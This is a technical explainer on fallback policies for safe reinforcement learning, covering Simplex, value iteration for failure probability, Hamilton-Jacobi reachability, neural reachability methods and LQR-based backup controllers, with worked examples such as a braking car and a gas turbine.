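# Fallback policies for safe reinforcement learning: learned from costs, precomputed by value iteration, or designed as linear controllers

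## What a fallback policy does and what it must guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a fallback policy is a second controller that takes over from the learning agent when the agent's next action could make a failure unavoidable. It steers the system (a robot, an aircraft, a turbine) to a set of states where it can keep the system safe. This lets the agent learn by trial and error on real equipment that a failure could destroy. Researchers also use the terms backup policy, recovery policy and safe policy with roughly the same meaning.

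### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state $s$, which includes everything about the system that affects what happens next, such as position and speed. It then picks an action $a$ and receives a numerical reward $r$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, and they may be deterministic or random. States, actions, rewards and dynamics make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

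The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function gives the return to expect from each state onwards under some policy. Its close relative, the Q-function $Q(s,a)$, does the same for each pair of state and action. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy only has to choose, in every state, the action with the largest value. Q-learning, one of the standard methods that Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019), in *The Actor-Advisor*, summarise, approaches that function by correcting the old estimate after every step:

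$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that actually followed and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The formula contains no model of the dynamics, which makes the method attractive but also risky, because an agent without a model mostly learns that an action is bad by taking it. Practitioners commonly add random actions so that the agent does not settle too early on what it already knows. García and Fernández (2015) remark in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most such exploration methods ignore the risk of an action.

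### Two policies and a switch

The agent's own policy, called the task policy, is trained to earn reward and proposes an action at every step. A switching rule tests each proposed action. If the action passes, the system executes it unchanged. Otherwise, the system executes the fallback policy's action, and the step counts as an intervention. The fallback policy steers the system toward a safe set, which is a set of states that violate no constraint and within which the fallback policy can keep the system indefinitely.

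The task policy can be a person instead of a computer program. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system then carried out its fallback policy, a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

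This arrangement does not depend on how the task policy works internally, so a designer who has verified the switching rule and the fallback does not have to verify them again when the task policy changes. This matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, where the task policy changes constantly.

### A car in front of a wall

A car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. A car with speed $v$ and deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so this one needs $400/10 = 40$ metres and takes four seconds.

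At 60 metres from the wall, the car can still stop in time. At 35 metres it no longer can, and even with the brakes fully on from that moment it hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The state at 35 metres is still permitted because it violates no constraint yet, so a check for collisions alone would not detect the problem. A state is recoverable if the fallback policy can bring the system from there to the safe set without leaving the permitted states on the way. If the fallback is full braking, the safe set consists of the states in which the car stands still in front of the wall, and the recoverable states are those with at least $v^2/2b$ metres to go, where $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ is its braking deceleration.

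At 41 metres the car is still recoverable, with one metre to spare. Suppose the controller decides ten times a second and the task policy proposes holding the current speed. The car would then travel two metres before the next decision and reach 39 metres, where it is no longer recoverable. A switching rule therefore has to evaluate the state that a proposed action leads to, not just the present state, and leave some margin if the prediction is uncertain.

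Recoverability depends on both the state and the fallback policy. If the fallback brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop, so the fallback cannot recover from the state at 50 metres, although harder braking would still save the car. Recoverability also depends on the time allowed. A fallback with a recovery horizon of three seconds can stop the car only from 15 m/s or less, however far away the wall is. Control theorists call the largest set of states that any admissible controller could keep free of violations the viability kernel, and the doomed states are the permitted states outside it. A weak fallback recovers from only part of the kernel. It can still be safe, but it has to intervene earlier, which leaves the task policy less room. Early intervention can also affect whether people leave the system on. Hobbs and colleagues report that, during the development of the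 F-16 system, one pilot thought a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

Some systems cannot stand still. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its safe set may consist of circles it can fly indefinitely in free airspace. A spacecraft's safe set may consist of orbits that keep clear of other objects.

Authors use "safe set" in incompatible ways. Hobbs and colleagues use it for any set of permitted states that a controller never lets the system leave, which excludes the car at 35 metres. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) use it for all permitted states, which includes that car. Here it means the set that the fallback policy tries to bring the system into and can keep it in. Hobbs and colleagues call this a backup set, and Kim, Menon and colleagues call it a terminal set. The fallback policy also never lets the system leave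 the recoverable states, since a car that can stop in time and brakes can still stop in time a moment later. This report names the two sets separately because a designer usually knows the smaller safe set beforehand and has to work out the larger set of recoverable states.

Kim and colleagues formally define a backup policy by two requirements. It must keep the system in the safe set once it is there. It must also return the system to the safe set from every state in some region around it, within the recovery horizon and without passing through a forbidden state. Without the second requirement, a controller that balances a pole but fails after the slightest disturbance would qualify.

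Given such a policy, the guarantee for the whole system follows by a short induction. The system starts in a recoverable state. If the task policy proposes an action that leads to another recoverable state, the system executes it. Otherwise, the system uses the fallback's action, which leads to a recoverable state by the definition of recoverability. The system is therefore in a recoverable state at every step, whatever the task policy proposes, and all recoverable states are permitted. The argument relies on the dynamics to predict both where the proposed action leads and what the fallback could still do from there. If either prediction is wrong, the induction fails.

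### Simplex

Control engineers had this arrangement before reinforcement learning researchers adopted it. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented the Simplex architecture as a remedy for a costly problem in factories, where people were afraid to change the control software. In one of their anecdotes, a line manager rejects a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

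The standard protection against faults was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority's output, but this does not help with upgrades. If only a minority of the computers run the new version, they are outvoted and the upgrade has no effect, while if the majority run it and it contains a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues instead allowed controllers to produce different outputs if each satisfied the same requirements on the state of the plant, and kept a trusted safety controller for plants that do not fail harmlessly by themselves. They divided the plant's states into operational ones, "mishap" states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. In a demonstration, they had a computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that the changes could improve the control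 but not degrade it.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the idea to a deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller builds on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity", meaning that the task controller can be arbitrarily complicated as long as a simple, well-understood controller can take over.

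Two features of Simplex fit reinforcement learning badly. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional version, the baseline controller stays in control forever once it has taken over. That is sensible after a faulty upgrade, but a learning agent would never regain control after its first serious mistake, so a fallback for reinforcement learning has to hand control back. Simplex also requires engineers to understand the plant well enough to identify the states from which the simple controller can recover it. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's class slides on an article by Sha, gives the example of chemical processes, where engineers typically lack a precise model and might have to find the recoverable region by experiment. Despite these problems, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026)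 still puts a Simplex-style loop around the learned controller for protection during operation.

### A backup policy for a gas turbine

In 2008, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues applied the idea to an exploring agent in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold $\tau$, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding fatal transitions from there, as with the car at 35 metres. A state is critical if some policy can still guarantee avoiding them, but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state, as with the car at 41 metres. A state is safe if no available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state.

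The method has two components, a safety function and a backup policy. The safety function estimates, for a state and an action, the lowest reward the system would ever receive if it took the action and followed the backup policy from then on. If the estimate is below $\tau$, the agent should not take the action. The backup policy leads the system back to a known region of safe states when the agent is in an unfamiliar state and cannot tell which actions are safe.

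Hans and colleagues obtained the backup policy in two ways. The first was to write it down, as a stand-in for the basic controller that many plants already have. The second was to learn it, from data that a teacher had generated and not from the agent's own accidents. Ordinary reinforcement learning would not do for this, because a policy that maximises a sum of rewards may accept one terrible reward for the sake of many good ones. They replaced the sum with a minimum:

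$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[\,R(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$. The value of an action is thus the worst single reward still to come, over all possible next states $s'$ and given the best choices afterwards. The backup policy takes the action for which this worst reward is highest. (Any constant below all the rewards also solves the equation, which is presumably why the authors ask for a "non-trivial" solution.)

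They tested both variants on BurnSim, a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. Its state consists of the fuel $f$ and the humming $h$ of the combustion chamber. Humming that becomes too heavy can damage the turbine. The agent can lower the fuel by 0.05, keep it, or raise it by 0.05. More fuel earns more reward, but each step multiplies the humming by $2f$, with a floor of $f/5$. The humming therefore grows when the fuel is above 0.5 and fades when the fuel is below 0.5.

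The turbine also has an equivalent of stopping distance. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 0.5, failure is already unavoidable. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, it needs nine steps to reach 0.5, and over those steps the humming grows by a factor of about 17.6, to 8.8. At that fuel level, humming above roughly 7.2 is fatal. An agent that looks only at its current reward would miss the danger, because the reward in the starting state is about 3.6, which is close to the best available.

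The handwritten backup policy raises the fuel if it is at 0.4 or below and otherwise lowers it. The fuel then hovers between 0.4 and 0.45, where the humming dies down. The learned backup policy came from a teacher's run of 324 transitions and stayed fixed while the agent explored. Exploration was safe in both experiments and covered large parts of the state space. The learned policy restricted the agent more, because the teacher's run was short and the resulting policy did not avoid low rewards as well as it could have, so the safety function ruled out actions earlier than necessary. One of the two learning methods tested on the exploration data still found a policy with the optimal average reward, 1.166, in both experiments.

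This is evidence that the scheme can work on a deterministic problem with two state variables and three actions. It is not a guarantee, because the safety function is a regression fitted to observed minima and nobody had bounded its error. Hans and colleagues list that error among their open questions, along with random dynamics and high-dimensional states.

### Why not simply constrain the cost?

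García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. Fallback policies belong to the latter. The best-known rival among the former is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost $c$ next to the reward and sets a limit on its expected sum:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

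If the cost is 1 when the system enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, episodes end at a failure, and the cost is not discounted, then the expected sum of costs is the probability of failure per episode. With $d = 0.01$, a policy that crashes in about 100 of 10,000 episodes satisfies the constraint. If risky driving earns more reward, the optimal policy will use up this allowance, because the problem does not reward it for crashing less often. That is reasonable for energy use or wear, where only the average matters, but not for failures of the only turbine in a plant.

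In theory, setting $d = 0$ rules out failures. But the constraint applies to the policy that solves the problem, and an agent without a model has to try other policies first, estimating the expected cost from experience. It learns where the cost is not zero largely by incurring it. A fallback checks each proposed action before it reaches the system. If the fallback itself learned from failures, the difficulty remains, and its estimates can be wrong in the same way as the agent's.

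### What must be known of the dynamics?

The simplest fallbacks are hand-written rules. Plisnier and colleagues let a robot learn to move on a table, with a backup policy that takes over near the edge and turns the robot until it no longer faces the drop. Rules like this one and the F-16's pull-up encode the designer's knowledge of how the system will respond to the manoeuvre. When the right manoeuvre is not obvious, there are three main ways to construct a fallback, which differ in how much of the dynamics they assume is known.

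A fallback's guarantee is generally weaker when less is known about the system beforehand. With a complete model and few enough states, value iteration can compute a fallback in advance for every state, and the guarantee can cover the whole modelled state space. If the model is good only near an equilibrium, such as a pendulum standing upright, linear-quadratic control gives a simple controller whose guarantee can cover a region around that point. With no model, reinforcement learning can train the fallback on a failure cost, but without further assumptions its safety can only be estimated from data. Even the strongest of these guarantees no longer holds when the real system deviates significantly from the model, as Hobbs and colleagues warn.

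## Computing the fallback in advance by value iteration

If the designer has a table of the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$, a computer can find the safest action in each state before the agent takes its first step. The fallback policy then only has to look up that action. The calculation uses no rewards, so the same fallback works for any task the agent later learns.

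### The procedure

The quantity to compute is $V(s)$, the lowest probability of ever entering a failure state that any policy can achieve from $s$. Value iteration finds it as follows:

1. Set $V = 1$ in every failure state and leave it there.
2. Set $V = 0$ in all other states.
3. Update every state that is not a failure state with
$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s')$$
4. Repeat step 3 until the values settle. In each state, the fallback policy takes the action that attains the minimum.

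After $k$ passes, $V_k(s)$ is the lowest achievable probability of failing within $k$ steps. This holds for $k=0$, because a system that has not failed cannot fail in zero steps. If it holds for $k$, then with $k+1$ steps to go, the policy picks an action and the system moves to some $s'$, from which the lowest achievable probability of failure is $V_k(s')$. The formula therefore gives the lowest achievable probability for $k+1$ steps. More steps mean more opportunities to fail, so the values never decrease from one pass to the next. They also cannot exceed 1, so they converge.

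No policy can have a probability of ever failing below the limit $V$. For every $k$, a policy's probability of ever failing is at least its probability of failing within $k$ steps, which is at least $V_k$. The fallback policy achieves the limit. Under its action, the expected value of $V$ in the next state equals $V$ in the present state. Over $k$ steps, $V(s)$ therefore equals the probability of having failed within those steps, plus a non-negative amount for the runs that have not failed. So the probability of failing within $k$ steps is at most $V(s)$ for every $k$.

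Every other fallback fails at least as often from each state as the one computed by value iteration, so the states with $V(s) < \epsilon$ form the largest set from which any fallback could recover with a failure probability below $\epsilon$. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) calls this the maximal probabilistic safe set and has an "exact" mode that computes it before training.

From a state with $V(s)=0$, the fallback's action can lead only to other states with $V=0$, because a single possible successor with a positive value would make the average positive. The fallback can therefore keep the system among these states forever, so they form the largest possible safe set. With a positive risk level, the fallback may not keep the system within that level, since a system that starts at $V=0.05$ can reach a state with $V=0.6$ by chance.

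The iteration starts at 0 because the equation can have more than one solution. In a state where the system can stand still, it may reduce to $V(s)=V(s)$, which any number solves. Starting at 0 leads to the smallest solution, which is the true probability. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) also characterises the maximum probability of reaching a state as the smallest solution.

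### An example with two actions

A robot stands near the edge of a table, in state E. If it chooses "back", it reaches safety with probability 0.7, slips and stays in E with probability 0.2, and falls with probability 0.1. If it chooses "wait", it stays in E with probability 0.95 and falls with probability 0.05. The safe state has value 0 and the fallen state has value 1, so only the value of E changes:

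| Pass | "back" | "wait" | $V(E)$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | wait |
| 2 | 0.1100 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | wait |
| 3 | 0.1195 | 0.1426 | 0.1195 | back |
| 4 | 0.1239 | 0.1635 | 0.1239 | back |
| Limit | 0.1250 | 0.1688 | 0.1250 | back |

In the third pass, for example, "back" gives $0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.0975 = 0.1195$. The limit solves $V = 0.1 + 0.2V$.

A fallback that looks only one or two steps ahead waits, because waiting for one step is half as dangerous as going back. If it plans again at every step with the same horizon, it waits every time. Half of the robots that follow this policy have fallen after 14 steps, and eventually all of them fall. Each calculation is correct for the steps it covers, but it leaves out that the robot will still be at the edge afterwards.

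A discount factor can cause the same problem. If each further step counts half as much as the one before, the expected cost is about 0.095 for waiting and 0.111 for going back, so the calculation favors waiting. The formula above therefore has no discount.

The horizon required depends on the system. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that some finite horizon is long enough to reveal every action that is too risky in the long run. They give the example of a car that can no longer stop before an obstacle and must hit it within a bounded time. In practice, they suggest increasing the horizon until the system is as safe as desired. Three steps are enough to find the right action in E, but detecting a hazard that builds up slowly takes many more.

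### When to stop

The computed values approach the true values from below, so stopping early makes every state look safer than it is. A common rule is to stop when a pass changes no value by more than some tolerance. For example, if a state's only action fails with probability 0.0001 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, the first pass gives a value of 0.0001. A tolerance of 0.001 would end the calculation there, although the true value is 1.

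The remedy is a second iteration from above, which fixes the states from which failure is certainly avoidable at 0 and starts all others at 1. For E, this gives 0.3, 0.16, 0.132 and 0.1264, so after four passes the true value must lie between 0.1239 and 0.1264. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), no stopping rule with guaranteed precision was known until a few years earlier, and the programs that check these models had no real guarantee. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) describes iterating from both sides as an answer to the imprecision of plain value iteration in two such programs, PRISM and Storm. For a fallback, the upper bound is the one that matters, and the ProbShield method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts by computing one.

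### The worst case in continuous time

An aircraft's state varies continuously, so its states can't be listed. Nobody knows the exact probability of each gust, but engineers are more likely to know how strong a gust can get. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability adapts the calculation to this situation. It replaces the probability of failure with a safety margin, and the average over next states with the worst next state.

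The tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, sets the problem up as a game between the controller and a disturbance. In their example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, the second aircraft's controls are the disturbance. Let $g(x)$ be a function of the state $x$ that is positive outside the failure states and zero or negative inside them, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The margin $V(x)$ is the smallest value that $g$ takes along the way, if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. In discrete time, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use a recursion that looks like this if $k$ counts the steps still to go:

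$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big[\,g(x),\ \max_u \min_d V_k\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big], \qquad V_0(x) = g(x)$$

Here $u$ is the control, $d$ is the disturbance and $f$ gives the next state. The outer minimum keeps the smallest margin so far. Without it, the result would depend only on where the system is at the end of the horizon, so an aircraft that flew through a forbidden zone and out again would count as safe.

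The order of $\max$ and $\min$ lets the disturbance respond to the control. A guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for whatever the controller does, even though, as Bansal and colleagues explain, a gust does not really react to the pilot.

For the car from the previous section, let $g$ be the distance $x$ to the wall. With enough time to brake to a stop from speed $v$ with deceleration $b$, the margin is

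$$V(x,v) = x - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, so the state at 41 metres has a margin of one metre. If a wet road could reduce the braking to 4 m/s², the margin would be minus nine metres, because it is calculated for the worst case, in which the car needs 50 metres to stop.

With smaller and smaller time steps, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. If $\tau$ is the time remaining,

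$$\max\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} - \max_u \min_d\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),\ \ V - g(x)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(0,x) = g(x)$$

where $f$ is now the rate of change of the state. The fallback policy takes the control that maximises the margin's rate of change, $u^* = \arg\max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)$. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, describe it as steering the system along the gradient of the value function, away from failure. For the car at 20 m/s, the margin changes at a rate of $-20 - 4a$ metres per second, where $a$ is the acceleration. Holding the speed costs 20 metres of margin every second, while full braking, with $a=-5$, costs none.

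*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that when the failure set does not move, the set of states with a positive margin shrinks as the horizon grows, towards the largest set from which the controller can avoid failure forever. This set is the viability kernel. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a filter built on exactly this set need not reduce the reward the agent can eventually reach.

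A worst-case guarantee is stronger than a probability, but less informative when no action is certain to prevent failure. In state E, the robot can fall at the next step whichever action it takes, so the worst-case calculation counts both actions as failures and gives no reason to prefer going back. It would also reject a manoeuvre that fails once in a billion attempts, unless the designer leaves that case out of the disturbance model.

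### The cost of a grid

To solve the equation, a computer normally divides the state space into cells and stores one value in each. With 100 cells per dimension, the car's two dimensions need 10,000 cells. At four bytes per value, four dimensions need $10^8$ cells and 400 megabytes, and six need $10^{12}$ cells and four terabytes. The solver also has to go over every cell many times.

A robot arm with only three joints already has six dimensions, because each joint contributes an angle and a speed. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, cite a report that the calculation took three days for a four-dimensional system, and they consider exact calculation intractable beyond five dimensions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations* puts the practical limit at roughly five or six and reports that even small problems take seconds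 to minutes, which is too slow to solve them again while the robot is moving.

Faster software helps only a little. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) reports a solver about ten times faster than other toolboxes. But adding a dimension multiplies the number of cells by 100, so even with the faster solver the computation would take about ten times as long as the original problem did with the slower one.

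Exploiting the structure of a system can save far more work. Bansal and colleagues describe how to split some systems into smaller subsystems, solve each separately and combine the results without losing accuracy. This works for a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, near hover. When a system does not split neatly, an approximate method can treat some of its states as disturbances. The method assumes the worst about those states, so it can err towards making the fallback intervene too early rather than too late. In finite tables, updating only the regions of states that matter can also save work, as *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* suggests, if upper and lower bounds show when to stop.

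### Replacing the grid with a neural network

A neural network can represent $V$ without a grid. The best-known method, DeepReach, samples states and times at random and trains the network to reduce the residual, which is the amount by which the differential equation fails to hold. This training needs no examples of correct values.

This makes much larger problems possible. Feng and colleagues tested their method on problems with up to 80 dimensions, and on a small racing car whose network receives over 16,000 inputs. They avoid using the gradient of $V$, which is hard for a network to approximate accurately in many dimensions. If the control and the disturbance enter the dynamics linearly, the best control is normally at one of its limits, such as steering fully left or fully right. So they try both limits, compare the values of the two resulting states, and train the policy on the better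 choice. They also train backwards from the end of the horizon, one window of time after another, and freeze each window before starting the next so that the training targets stay fixed.

The designer loses the guarantee, because a network gives the true margin only if the residual is zero everywhere, which never happens in practice. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences on the two-aircraft problem, which has only three dimensions in relative coordinates, so the right answer can be computed on a grid with 81 points per dimension. DeepReach overestimated the margin in about 34% of states, and in about 53% when the same problem was written in six dimensions.

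Most of these errors did no harm, because they did not change the sign of the margin. DeepReach classified only 0.2% of the unsafe states as safe in three dimensions and 1.2% in six. But such mistakes tend to occur near the boundary, where the fallback has to take over in time. Givens and colleagues started simulated flights from states that the exact solution verified as safe and let the fallback take over when the network's margin reached zero. Against a pursuer in three dimensions, 4.6% of flights ended in a collision, compared with 17.8% without the fallback. A perfect value function would have prevented all collisions except those caused by grid and time-step errors.

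To err on the safe side, their own method, ConDR, trains the network to keep the residual below $-\epsilon$ instead of near zero, which pushes the estimated margin below the true one. A further term in the training objective prevents the network from meeting this condition by classifying every state as unsafe. In the same test, ConDR had no collisions. In six dimensions, against an adversary that had learned to cause collisions, its collision rate was 7.8%, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never overestimates the margin and underestimates it by at most $\epsilon\tau$. The trained network only approximates that solution, and it violated the required inequalities at 1% to 3% of sampled points.

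There was no exact solution to compare with for their problems with 9 and 13 dimensions, so they used a statistical test adapted from Lin and Bansal. The test bounds the violation on 99% of the sampled states and times with a confidence of 0.999. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't cover the remaining 1%, and a task policy optimized for reward may well reach those states more often than random sampling does.

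### Rules about histories

So far, failure has depended only on the present state, but some rules also depend on what happened earlier. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and Goodall and Belardinelli require it to surface within 30 steps of picking one up. The submarine's position alone does not show whether it is on time or already too late.

The solution is to add the missing memory to the state. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states $q$ that changes state according to what it observes. For this rule the automaton is essentially a countdown. It starts when the submarine picks up a diver, resets at the surface, and enters a failure state if the time runs out. Let $L(s')$ be the relevant facts about state $s'$, such as "diver on board" or "at the surface", and let $\Delta$ be the automaton's transition rule. The combined system has states $(s,q)$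 and the dynamics

$$P\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \Delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In this product, breaking the rule means reaching a failure state, and value iteration works as before. If the submarine needs 12 steps to surface, it can recover with 20 steps left on the countdown but not with 11. The fallback policy can behave differently in the two cases even though the submarine is in the same place.

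The price is a larger table. The rule about 30 steps needs an automaton with 31 states, so the table gets 31 times as many. A second rule that Goodall and Belardinelli test, which combines running out of oxygen, enemy hits and surfacing without a diver, needs 5. Enforcing both could multiply the original number by 155. (In the actual game they did not compute a table, since the agent sees images, and they used a learned model of the game instead.)

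The method covers rules for which a finite automaton can detect every violation after finitely many steps. It covers "surface eventually" only if the rule includes a deadline, because without one, a submarine that has not surfaced yet can always still do so.

### When the table is wrong

If an entry in the table is wrong, the fallback can be confidently wrong as well.

Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities add up over time. If, for every state and action, the estimated probability of any set of next states is off by at most $\eta$, the estimated probability of failing within $H$ steps can be off by as much as $H\eta$. An error of 0.01 per step can therefore grow to 0.3 over 30 steps. To limit this, Goodall and Belardinelli require the error per step to be at most $\epsilon'/H$, where $\epsilon'$ is the total error they can tolerate. Estimating the probabilities this accurately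 from data requires on the order of $(H/\epsilon')^2\,|S|\log(|A||S|/\delta)$ visits to each pair of state and action, including pairs with dangerous actions. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the estimate is too far off. For 1,000 states, 30 steps and a total error of 0.01, the first two factors alone come to nine billion.

With less data, the most natural approach is to estimate the probabilities and treat the estimates as exact, but a small error can then make the fallback unsafe. Suppose the robot is observed waiting in state E 20 times, and each wait has a 0.05 probability of a fall. With a probability of 36%, it never falls in those 20 trials, and the estimated risk of waiting is zero. Value iteration then gives $V(E)=0$, and the fallback waits forever, which is certain to end in a fall.

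In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) criticized earlier work, including the gas turbine method of Hans and colleagues, for judging safety by the best estimate of the dynamics and ignoring how uncertain that estimate was. They give an example with two equally likely models, where a policy is safe under the average of the two but unsafe given the actual uncertainty.

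For example, a door may be either always locked or always open, with probability 0.5 each. In the average model, every push opens it with probability 0.5, so a robot that keeps pushing eventually gets out. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of never getting out. The average model treats each push as a new coin toss, even though the door stays locked or open throughout.

Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe at level $\delta$ if, when somebody recalls the agent, a return policy gets it back to its home state with probability at least $\delta$. The return policy must be the same for all the models that the agent considers possible, since the agent does not know which one is true. Knowing that there is a way back on either the left or the right does not help if the agent cannot tell which and the wrong choice is fatal.

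Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely. They compute a cautious bound instead. It uses the average model but subtracts a correction at every step:

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(0,\ P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average model, and the expectation is over the possible models $P$. The correction is zero if all the models are the same and becomes more negative the more they differ. (The paper's theorem has a maximum where its algorithm has a minimum, but only the minimum can give a lower bound.) For the door, the correction is $-0.5$ per push, and the bound on the probability of getting out is 0, while the true probability is 0.5. So the method is safe but pessimistic. In one of the paper's experiments, it overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

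In simulated terrain where an agent could climb down into places it could not leave, their method explored a whole map on which a standard exploration method got stuck. This worked because the agent could learn about a square before entering it, which would have been impossible if its uncertainty about each square had been independent of the others.

A designer who knows which transitions are possible can compute the zero-risk safe set without knowing their probabilities, because whether $V(s)$ is zero doesn't depend on how likely each possible transition is. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from this knowledge and estimate the probabilities while the agent explores. A designer can use such estimates cautiously by giving each probability a range and planning for the worst values in it.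 For example, twenty waits without a fall are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 14% per step. A fallback that assumed a 14% risk would go back instead of waiting, provided that its information about "back" was good enough.

In the continuous version, the disturbance can cover some of the model's errors. Givens and colleagues tested this by making the pursuing aircraft faster and the evading one slower than the model assumed. ConDR's collision rate stayed about the same until the relative change in speed reached roughly $\epsilon$, and then rose. Their main comparison used $\epsilon = 0.02$, which covers an error of about 2%. Larger values of $\epsilon$ tolerated larger errors but also classified more safe states as unsafe.

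Bansal and colleagues describe a framework that adjusts this caution during operation. It updates the safety analysis with new observations and also intervenes when they reduce confidence in the analysis. With this protection, a quadrotor learned by reinforcement learning without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. Shih and colleagues instead train a fallback for many possible robot masses and shapes, and narrow down the possibilities while the robot operates. They report that the robot reliably avoided obstacles, but tested this only in simulation.

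## Designing a linear fallback controller with LQR

Near a point of rest, many machines respond almost linearly, so doubling the displacement doubles its effect. A fallback that only has to work in this region can be a linear controller, which avoids the large tables of the previous section. For a robot with 11 state variables and 3 motors, a grid with 100 cells per dimension would have $10^{22}$ cells, while a linear controller is a matrix of 33 numbers. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard way to compute this matrix. It is harder to find a set of states that the robot never leaves under the resulting controller.

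### Choosing an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a state $x_{eq}$ together with an input $u_{eq}$ that keeps the system there, so $f(x_{eq},u_{eq})=x_{eq}$, where $f$ gives the next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives as examples a cart with a pole balanced upright on it, a walking robot standing still, a hovering quadcopter and a swimming robot treading water.

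A system can be at equilibrium while moving. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) describes a simulated vehicle by its position across the lane, its speed and its heading. The distance travelled is not part of the state, so driving straight ahead at 5 m/s in the middle of the lane is an equilibrium.

The equilibrium has to be a permitted state, and the inputs that hold the system there should leave some margin before their limits. Yun and colleagues simulate a quadrotor whose thrust can range from zero to four times its weight. Hovering takes thrust equal to the weight, which leaves three times the weight for accelerating upwards but only one times the weight for accelerating downwards. The smaller margin limits which states a symmetric safe set can contain.

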